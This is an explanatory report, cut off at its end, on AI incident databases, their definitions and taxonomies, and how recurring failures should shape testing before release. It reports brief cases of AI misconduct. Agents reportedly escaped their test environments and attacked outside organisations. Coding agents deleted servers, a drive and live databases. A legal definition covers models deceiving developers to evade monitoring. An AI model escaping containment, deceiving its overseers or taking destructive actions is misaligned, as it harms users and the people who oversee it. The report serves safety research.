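# Recurring failures in AI incident databases and what they imply for testing before release

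## AI incidents, incident databases and testing before release

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm. Examples include a car under automated control hitting a lorry, a chatbot inventing court cases that a lawyer then cites in a filing, and a fraudster cloning a voice to empty a bank account. Several public databases collect reports of such events, mostly from the news. They are meant to let a team about to release a new system look up what went wrong with similar ones and test for the same problems.

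The idea of an AI incident database comes from aviation. Sean McGregor, an engineer, began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 and opened it to the public in November 2020. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that air travel owes much of its safety to a shared archive of past accidents and less serious incidents. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor credited the archive with only part of that fall, which seems right, since better safety systems and training reduced deaths directly.

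Aviation and AI use the word "incident" differently. In aviation, an accident involves death or substantial damage, while an incident only raises the risk of one. For example, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them. In writing about AI, "incident" usually means the harm itself, and an incident in the aviation sense is called a "near miss", an event that almost caused harm.

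An aviation record contains flight-log data and the findings of expert investigators, whereas an AIID record consists mostly of press articles. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, concedes that companies and governments have not participated as hoped and attributes this to product liability. A company that writes a frank account of how its system hurt someone may have to hand it to the plaintiff's lawyers.

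### The four databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation that McGregor co-founded, runs the AIID. Contributors send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide what qualifies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that just 123 named people had sent 4,932 of 5,866 submissions. Editors put all reports of one event under one numbered record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an inquiry months later, editors add reports of the inquiry to the existing record.

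The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software to find and classify incidents for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the group receives the most common label. To catch duplicates, a model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones.

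AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It is now an open repository, which *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes as manually curated. Anyone can propose an entry through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form. The repository also covers controversies, including disputes over secretive systems where nobody has yet shown an injury.

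The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel AIID records by risk, cause and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. It collects no incidents of its own, so a trend that appears in both the tracker and the AIID is only one piece of evidence.

| Database | Who selects the entries | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors, from submissions | 1,460 incidents in about May 2026; record numbers reached 1697 in September |
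| AIM | Language models, from a news feed | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in about May 2026; about 19,660 of both together on 5 December |
| AIAAIC | Human editors, from research and submissions | Roughly 2,000 or more |
| MIT tracker | The AIID's editors; a model adds labels | 1,600 AIID incidents |

The May figures come from Mengesha and colleagues. The September figure is the ID number of the newest record, taken from the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page. It is slightly higher than the true count because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new records from May to July 2026, or about 50 a month. AIM grew by about 5,000 entries between May and December, or roughly 25 a day.

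The figure for AIAAIC is the least certain. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes AIAAIC's classification scheme as drawing on over 2,000 incidents, which may differ from the total number in the repository.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, is much bigger than the AIID, partly because it includes hazards, which made up 37% of its entries in May and which the AIID files separately. AIM's software also applies the hazard label broadly. In the first days of December 2026, it labelled as hazards a speech by the head of MI6, an investor's warning about human extinction, and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot, though none of these involved a near miss.

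Double counting also inflates AIM's count. AIM gathers articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. Duplicates can also appear on the same day. On 4 December AIM carried two entries about what looks like a single fall in the price of Bitcoin, and both attributed it to fears that AI would break Bitcoin's cryptography. AIM can also undercount by combining many incidents in one entry. One entry from the same day covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year, whereas an AIID editor would look for the individual frauds.

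*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available check on how much of the gap is real. The study took the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM as of September 2026, dropped AIM reports in which no harm had occurred, and merged duplicates across all three. That left 9,001 incidents. The two hand-edited databases, the AIID and AIAAIC, together had 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129, more than twice as many, appeared only in AIM, which is automated. Most of these extra incidents are probably in AIM because its software reads the world's press and finds events that no volunteer submits. The same figures imply that AIAAIC has more than a thousand incidents missing from the AIID, so a tester who searches only one database will miss many incidents. None of these totals measures how often AI causes harm, because much harm never reaches the press.

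### What counts as an incident

The AIID's definition of an incident is broad. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines it as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record claims and do not rule on them. To decide whether a system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not have malfunctioned or been the main cause.

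The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms a hazard. AIAAIC's definition, as reproduced in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), requires a sudden, publicly known event that amounts to a crisis, loss or disruption. The harm may be actual or only potential.

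Three events show where these definitions part company.

| Event | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated car injures a pedestrian | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| Bank staff stop a customer from paying an AI-assisted scammer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard on the definition; AIM labelled one such case an incident | Probably an incident, once public |
| Researchers fool a sign-recognition system with an altered stop sign | Issue | Hazard | Doubtful: potential harm, but no disruption or loss |

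In a real case from Miaoli, Taiwan, a fraudster used AI-generated photographs to court an 81-year-old man and asked him for money for funeral expenses. Bank staff and police recognised the images as fakes, and he paid nothing. Under the OECD's definitions, this was a hazard at most, because nobody suffered one of the listed harms. AIM's classifier still labelled it an incident, on the grounds that the AI system had led to an attempted harm. One case is little evidence of how often the classifier does this, but it means users cannot assume that every AIM "incident" involved actual harm.

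Atherton and McGregor discuss an almost identical case, in which a bank employee interrupts a voice-cloning scam, and count it as near harm. Unlike the other two definitions, theirs requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this condition, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The rule keeps routine safety stops out of the database, but testers will therefore find few examples there of built-in safeguards that worked.

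The stop sign example comes from *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). Two years after the AI Incident Database (AIID) launched, it had a backlog of reports about dangers that had not yet hurt anyone, so its editors created a category called "issue" for them. A demonstrated vulnerability stays an issue until somebody exploits it. Issues may be as useful to testers as incidents, since each issue describes a known way to make a system fail, often including the method.

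Older safety-critical industries also collect near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine cases of incident reporting in such industries. The basic design choices they identify include who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and how far a risk must have materialised before anyone reports it.

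### Legal duties to report

Legislators define incidents much more narrowly than the databases do. Under the EU AI Act of June 2024, a "serious incident" is a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 allows two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and fifteen for the rest. This duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and Article 55 places a separate reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act phases in its duties by category, so providers have to check the current timetable for their own products.

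California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. Its "critical safety incident" has four forms:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or copies them out, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
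- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The last form requires no harm, so it is close to a near miss. Developers have fifteen days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. The stopped scam and the altered stop sign would not trigger any of these laws.

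As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. H.R. 9333, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define competing terms such as hazard, failure mode, misuse and security incident, and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor describes the bill's starting points as voluntary and expects a hard fight over thresholds.

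These laws will not add much to the public databases soon. The EU's rules give no authority a mandate to pool the reports or publish them, and the two state laws do not require public disclosure either. US securities law exists to protect shareholders, but it does produce public documents, because listed companies must warn investors of material risks, including those of their AI systems. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

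### Kinds of testing before release

Pre-deployment testing means any evaluation of a system before it goes into use. The company that builds a system is often not the one that deploys it, so both can test it beforehand. In September 2026 the AIID listed an incident in which an AI medical scribe reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's record. A vendor can check a scribe for invented statements before selling it, and a clinic can check it again on its own consultations before using it.

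Atherton and McGregor, by default, exclude errors that stay inside a test, so a failure that testers catch and fix normally leaves no record in the AIID. The database collects failures that testers missed, never looked for, or found before the system was released anyway, and press articles rarely report which of these happened.

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. It is easy to repeat, so developers can run it on every version of a system and compare how often each one fails. Popchanovska and colleagues cite studies in which general-purpose language models gave invented answers to between 58% and 88% of checkable questions about US federal court cases, and in which research tools from two legal publishers did so on more than 17% of queries. Those figures describe older models, but they show that a benchmark can measure the failure behind *Mata v. Avianca*,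 the case in which a US court penalised two lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. However, a benchmark covers only what its designers thought to include.

In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make the system fail. Red-teamers adapt as they go, which helps them find rare and serious weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss. But the method is expensive, and Popchanovska and colleagues note that it may not cover broad classes of risk systematically. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will run into it.

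In a field trial, the system runs in its real setting under some restriction: with a safety driver, on a single hospital ward, or in parallel with the existing process while nobody acts on its outputs. Real settings contain things that test designers forget. A woman in China was once shamed for jaywalking after a camera system detected her photograph on the side of a bus. McGregor argues from this case that safety tests for self-driving cars must include such images. A field trial of a few weeks on a busy street would probably have exposed the system to one.

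Tests with users examine what people do with an output, which matters whenever harm depends on somebody believing it. A social network's translation tool rendered "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested the man who had posted it. McGregor thought in 2020 that no technical fix could rule out such mistakes and recommended a clear label on machine-translated text. Developers can learn whether a police officer would notice the label, or give it any weight, only by testing it with people.

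Staged release gives the system to a small share of users first and widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. This is only partly testing before release, since the first users bear real risk, but it can reveal rare failures because it covers many more uses than a benchmark. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a benchmark of 1,000 representative questions has about a 1% chance of showing it, while 300,000 real uses have about a 95% chance. The larger number of uses helps only if someone is watching for the failure and can still withdraw the system.

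Laboratory tests of agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a command line, can themselves cause damage. On 4 December 2026 AIM listed a report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations. An agent's test environment therefore needs a safety check before the test begins.

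## How incidents are classified

After editors accept an incident, they or other researchers label it so that people can search for it and compare it with others. Labels can describe the harm, what went wrong (the failure mode) and why (the cause). In the Australian medical scribe case, the harm was a false entry in a patient's record, and the failure mode was an invented statement. The cause could have been poor audio, a weak model or a clinician who did not check the note. Testers mostly need the failure mode and the cause, because a test has to reproduce them, but press articles tend to describe the harm best and the cause worst.

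A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning them. The main taxonomies for AI incidents differ in which of the three questions they answer.

### Harm: the CSET framework

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a scheme for classifying harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets four requirements: (1) an entity (a person, organisation, place or thing) that experienced (2) harm or a reasonable chance of it, with (3) a direct link to the behaviour of (4) an AI system.

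The third requirement is close to the AIID's test of whether a system is implicated. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase exclude this case, since the train's AI had nothing to do with the crash.

The scheme then divides harm into two types. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. It covers injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm includes discrimination, violations of privacy or other rights, and harmful content. If a small child watches a violent video, an onlooker may see tears but cannot observe the psychological harm. One incident can involve both types. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The accusations pushed many families into debt,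 which is a tangible harm, and the model treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, which is an intangible harm.

CSET's version for the AIID also grades how close a tangible harm came to happening. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light because of the angle of the sun. Coders record a harm event if it hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear, and an issue if the junction is empty. They don't grade intangible harm this way because the source articles rarely contain enough detail.

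CSET applied the scheme to nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. That is about a fifth of the incidents on file in May 2026, so anyone who filters the AIID by a CSET label misses most of the database. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, also from CSET, identifies six mechanisms of harm using more than 200 of the incidents CSET classified.

### Causes: Goals, Methods and Failures

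The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) classifies the technical causes of incidents. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed it for cases where outsiders seldom know the exact cause and have to infer it (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*).

A coder begins with the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which is nearly always clear from the press report. The coder then infers the likely method from expert knowledge and from the methods used by systems with the same goal in earlier incidents. Finally, the coder infers the technical failure, for example "concept drift", in which the world changes after training and the patterns a model learned no longer hold. The coder marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only likely, and links it to supporting passages.

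In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor describe, 51% of the labels were only "potential". Coders assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, compared with 1.20 goals. These causes give testers a list of things to check, but they are a poor basis for counting causes because many are educated guesses. Coders also consult earlier labels, so the guesses are not independent and an early mistake can spread to later incidents.

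GMF also does not help with incidents in which no technical failure occurred. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) give deepfakes as an example in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. A fraudster's voice-cloning tool may work exactly as its developer intended.

### The MIT taxonomies

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's labels for cause and risk come from two taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues explain that MIT's researchers designed both to classify risks in general and later applied them to incidents.

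The causal taxonomy has three fields, which record who or what mainly caused the problem (an AI, a human or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. These fields are too broad to identify a technical fault. The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains, including misinformation, misuse and human-computer interaction. Sidhu and colleagues describe the domain taxonomy as harm-oriented, but some of its subdomains are failure modes, such as "lack of capability or robustness", which could lead to almost any harm.

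According to the *Harm Taxonomy*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker also uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the categories come from CSET's work, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the rating does not necessarily mean that minor harm occurred. The scale leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. Separate labels give each incident's risk level under the EU AI Act and its impact on national security.

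### The OECD reporting framework

The OECD's framework is a common form for reporting incidents, and it covers much more than harm. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 criteria from four existing sources, including the AIID and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of the sources or added something essential, and seven of these are mandatory.

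The criteria fall into eight dimensions: basic facts about the incident, details of the harm, affected people and principles, economic context, data and input, the AI model, its task and output, and other information. Good answers about the model and its data would help testers a great deal, but Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may need further guidelines to collect information about causes from those with privileged access to it.

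### Codes for bias, miscalibration and poor traceability

Three kinds of failure matter especially to testers. Bias means a system's errors or outputs differ systematically between groups of people. Miscalibration means a system's stated confidence does not match how often it is right. Poor traceability means nobody can reconstruct which system, version, data, input and person produced an outcome.

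| Scheme | Bias | Miscalibration | Poor traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Yes, as differential treatment | No harm category | No harm category |
| GMF | "Distributional bias", as a cause | Coders can create a tag | Coders can create a tag |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Yes, under discrimination and toxicity | No domain; closest is lack of capability or robustness | No domain; closest is AI system safety, failures and limitations |
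| MIT severity scale | Through the categories based on CSET's | Not a type of harm | Not a type of harm |
| OECD | Indirectly, as a violation of rights or of the fairness principle | No dimension | Indirectly, through the principles of transparency and accountability |

Incident databases cover bias best because discrimination is itself a harm. Miscalibration is usually recorded as the harm it leads to, such as a wrong diagnosis or a wrongful arrest. Poor traceability seldom injures anyone directly, though it can stop investigators from finding the cause of an injury. A search by label will therefore find many bias incidents and almost none of the other two, however often they occur. Testers who want cases of miscalibration or poor traceability have to read the articles.

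The bias labels also differ in meaning. CSET's records that a group received worse treatment, while GMF's records a suspected technical cause, which might produce unequal treatment or just make the system less accurate for everyone.

### One crash under every scheme

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

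The AI Incident Database's record of the crash, *Incident 4*, contains 25 press reports. An early one from Quartz wrongly placed Herzberg at a crosswalk. Later articles blamed either a software fault, citing anonymous sources, or the operator, who police said was streaming a television show. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers. Its article drew on documents that US investigators released about two weeks before they ruled on the cause.

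Those investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, and had the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5 seconds:** the software switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each switch it discarded the history of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path.
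- **1.2 seconds:** it recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms.
- **0.2 seconds:** it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften a collision.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. The operator looked up from a phone about one second before impact.

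The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

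The table shows how each scheme would describe the crash. The MIT labels come from the AIID record, where software assigned them. The GMF and OECD labels come from applying those schemes to the board's findings.

| Scheme | Label | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm event: a death | Measure how far the car reduces its speed when it can no longer avoid a collision |
| GMF | Goal: driving. Known failure: unstable classification of objects | Replay sensor data and check that the software keeps track of a person when the classification changes |
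| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Try the complete car on a closed course before it uses public roads |
| MIT domain | Lack of capability or robustness | Run simulated crossings at night, away from crosswalks and with bicycles |
| OECD | Injury to a person; a self-driving car under human supervision | Check whether alerts give the operator enough time to act |
| NTSB finding | Inattentive operator and weak safety management | Observe operators over long, uneventful shifts |

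Each label is defensible, but a tester who followed only one would miss most of the problems. Better object classification would not have made the operator watch the road, and the software would still have had its faults on the next drive even if the operator had been paying attention.

Some of the labels also depend on what the coder has read. A coder who has read only the press reports could reasonably label the main cause "AI", but the NTSB's finding would support "human". "Post-deployment" is debatable too. The car was on a public road, but Uber was still developing it and the drive was a test. A tester who searched only for pre-deployment failures would not find the crash.

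### One entry, many harms

The Dutch benefits scandal is a single incident in the AIID, although it harmed thousands of families. Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, use it to show how hard it is to say where an incident starts and ends. Outsiders don't know exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, as many children went into foster care. Editors could have opened a record for each family, but the public reports mostly describe the scandal as a whole.

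The AIID also groups a number of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot into one entry, with 22 reports. Two crashes may have had quite different causes, such as sudden braking on a motorway and a misread stop sign. Paeth and colleagues found that reports often lack the technical details needed to tell such causes apart.

The AIID's editors introduced the "variant" to handle repeated failures. A variant is an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. Editors file it under the original record, and it does not need press coverage. Variants could be very useful to testers, because several of them would show that a failure recurs in ordinary use. But an editor has to know the cause to apply the definition properly, and the cause is the detail press reports most often omit.

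Matching a new article to an incident already on file is easier. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained on AIID data covering 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The software converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning, then ranks existing incidents by similarity. The correct incident was among the top three for 98.2% of test reports. When the software used titles alone, that share fell to 77.2%, and a standard keyword method reached 58.4%.

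The software should save editors time, but it only ranks old incidents, so editors still have to decide whether an article describes a new one. Russo and colleagues also warn that reports with similar wording can describe incidents with different causes. The method is therefore better suited to collecting reports of one crash than to deciding whether two crashes are variants.

### Do coders agree?

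If two people label the same incident differently, a count of the labels depends partly on who did the work. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two coders agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8.

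How often annotators agree depends heavily on what they are asked to classify. Hoffmann and Frase report that their annotators identified death most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the effect on fans disappointment, and others would call it emotional distress. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) also calls separating tangible from intangible harm, and direct from indirect, "trickier than first meets the eye". Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it.

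Coders can agree much more closely when they have a narrow set of causes and a good rulebook. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of services that run AI models into four root causes, such as infrastructure or model configuration. A second round of labelling on 31 of them gave a kappa of 0.89. The labellers were engineers classifying real production incidents, so the result probably does not carry over to volunteers working from newspaper articles.

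*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an outside engineer assigned the same class to all 20 incidents in a sample. With so few incidents, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 14%. In two cases of invented legal advice or citations, both coders recognised that the mechanism was hallucination but chose the class for legal liability because that was the consequence. Although they agreed on this label, it would not lead a tester to the failure.

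### Language models as classifiers

Language models can label thousands of incidents cheaply, and they seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Popchanovska and colleagues measured this for labels describing how organisations responded to incidents, using the Jaccard index (the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number either used). Two human annotators scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. Agreement was much worse for some categories, such as measures against conflicts of interest, where the kappa between the two humans was 0.17.

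Those results cover responses to incidents, which may be easier or harder to label than causes. The MIT AI Incident Tracker similarly claims that its model's labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It has not yet published the supporting article, and it advises users to treat trends as indicative. Mengesha and colleagues compared a model with human raters on two topics, injuries from automated vehicles and chatbots, but ran the model only once, so their test cannot show whether it would give the same answers again.

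Another approach is to have several models vote. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk or mark them as out of scope. The study treats disagreement between the models as a sign that a case is ambiguous, so human reviewers can sensibly start with those cases. It also reports that its measurements are weaker for harms such as discrimination and deepfake misuse, where the data consist of 342 news-style summaries from AIAAIC. The scheme correctly counts a biased hiring tool as out of scope because it is not a security flaw in a language model, so someone looking for bias would need a different taxonomy.

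None of these studies shows that the labels are true. Coders who read the same articles lack the same facts, whether they are people or models. Ten coders with the 2018 press coverage of the Tempe crash might all have chosen "software fault" without being able to know about the one-second braking delay. High agreement makes a label good enough for finding similar cases, but designing a test around a cause requires evidence from an investigation, a court case or the developer.

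### One taxonomy or several?

Some researchers argue for a single standard because the databases record different information. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AIID and AIAAIC as of May 2024 and found only six fields in common: ID number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. AIAAIC also recorded countries and sectors, which were missing from the AIID's basic fields, while only the AIID recorded who was harmed. A bank therefore could not search both databases at once for incidents in its sector that harmed customers. Agarwal and Nene recommend standard taxonomies of incidents and harms, standard fields, and regular audits for misclassified entries. Perset and colleagues add that governments should agree on a format before setting up reporting schemes, because changing them later would be expensive.

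Sidhu and colleagues argue that different taxonomies can coexist, but that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because a legal definition determines who has to report. Taxonomies serve different purposes, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. A single fixed taxonomy would also become outdated. For example, most current systems would fall under "other" in a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Constant revision would avoid that but make old and new records hard to compare.

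The Tempe crash supports keeping several taxonomies, since using only one would have obscured most of the useful tests. The databases could still share a core of factual fields, such as the system and its version, the deployer, the setting, the people harmed and the sources, and record interpretation in separate labels for harm, failure mode and cause. The OECD's form comes closest to this.

Filling in the labels is a bigger problem than choosing them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that the AIID's core fields were nearly always complete, but most records were missing some or all taxonomy labels. Language models can fill many of those gaps from the articles on file, but they cannot supply a cause that no article reports.

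## Which failures recur in the databases

McGregor argued for an incident database on the grounds that companies "repeatedly make the same mistakes" with intelligent systems. Failures can recur in several ways, and testers should respond differently to each.

The same system may fail repeatedly in the same way. CSET recounts that US road-safety regulators found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A carmaker that knows of one such crash can reconstruct it and test every later version of its software against it.

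Different systems may fail in the same way. Atherton's survey of the records the AIID added between February and April 2026 lists reports that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted an organisation's servers and database, that Google's Antigravity erased a user's entire D: drive, and that a Cursor agent deleted a company's live database. Anyone releasing another coding agent should first check what it does when a routine task gives it access to live data.

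The same harm may also have unrelated causes. A Tennessee woman spent months in jail after a reported facial-recognition error. A Florida woman went to jail after a former boyfriend allegedly submitted a screenshot of text messages he had faked with AI. More accurate face matching would not have prevented the Florida woman's jailing.

Published counts mostly cover failure modes or harms across a whole database. They don't show how often any one system repeats a failure, because that would require every record to identify the system and its version.

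### Four counts of recorded failures

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (October 2025) classified a random sample of AIID incidents. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) coded every incident that the AIID held on 13 January 2025. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covered only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The fourth count comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives its totals for each risk domain.

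| Count | Incidents | Coding | Most common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 200 at random from the AIID; published October 2025 | CSET's author; several labels allowed | AI failure 89 (44.5%); misuse or harm by design, impossible to tell which, 48 (24%) |
| Gao and colleagues | All 874 in the AIID, 13 January 2025 | Two people; several labels allowed | Unreliable system 440 (50.3%); harmful or biased output 283 (32.4%); irresponsible or unintended use 270 (30.9%); malicious use 242 (27.7%) |
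| Li and colleagues | 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC; published May 2025 | Two people; several labels allowed | Malicious use 198 (39.7%); problematic data collection 86 (17.2%); undisclosed or unwelcome use 80 (16.0%); hallucination 56 (11.2%) |
| MIT tracker, from Giudici and colleagues | 1,498 from the AIID, 10 June 2026 | Language model; one domain each | Malicious actors 567 (37.9%); system safety, failures and limitations 314 (21.0%); discrimination and toxicity 243 (16.2%); misinformation 196 (13.1%) |

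The tracker's three remaining domains are privacy and security (112 incidents), human-computer interaction (42) and socioeconomic and environmental harm (24).

Malfunction is the most common category in the counts from CSET and Gao's team, while malicious use is the most common in those from Li's team and the MIT tracker. Much of that disagreement comes from how each group counted.

### Six ways that AI leads to harm

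CSET based its six mechanisms on labelled incidents that it had not chosen at random, and the AIID had since grown by more than half. Mia Hoffmann, who wrote the study, therefore checked the scheme on a new random sample of 200 incidents.

In three of the mechanisms, somebody intends harm:

- Harm by design: a developer builds the system to hurt people, such as an app that makes fake nude images.
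- AI misuse: a user turns an ordinary system to harm, as when members of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to say hateful things.
- Attacks on AI systems: somebody tricks or tampers with the system itself, for example with prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards.

In the other three, nobody does:

- AI failure: the system makes an error, breaks down, loses accuracy or produces biased output. An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the people on one disability programme.
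- Failure of human oversight: the people who should catch an error let it through. Software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspected cheating, and reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid. The UK government then cancelled visas.
- Integration harm: a working system does damage in the setting where people put it. Starbucks used software to match shifts to expected custom, which left staff with unpredictable hours and pay.

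AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism, but the category is very broad and includes bias along with every kind of error. The sample is also fairly small, so the share in the whole database could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 51%.

In 48 incidents someone intended harm, but the reports contained too little information for Hoffmann to tell whether the AI system had been misused or designed to cause harm. The difference matters for testing because if red-teamers find that a general image generator will undress people in photographs, its developer can block such requests, whereas the developer of an app made for that purpose has no reason to run the test. Hoffmann also treated harm in borderline cases as unintended unless there was evidence of intent, so the sample may contain more deliberate harm than the labels suggest.

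### What developers worry about

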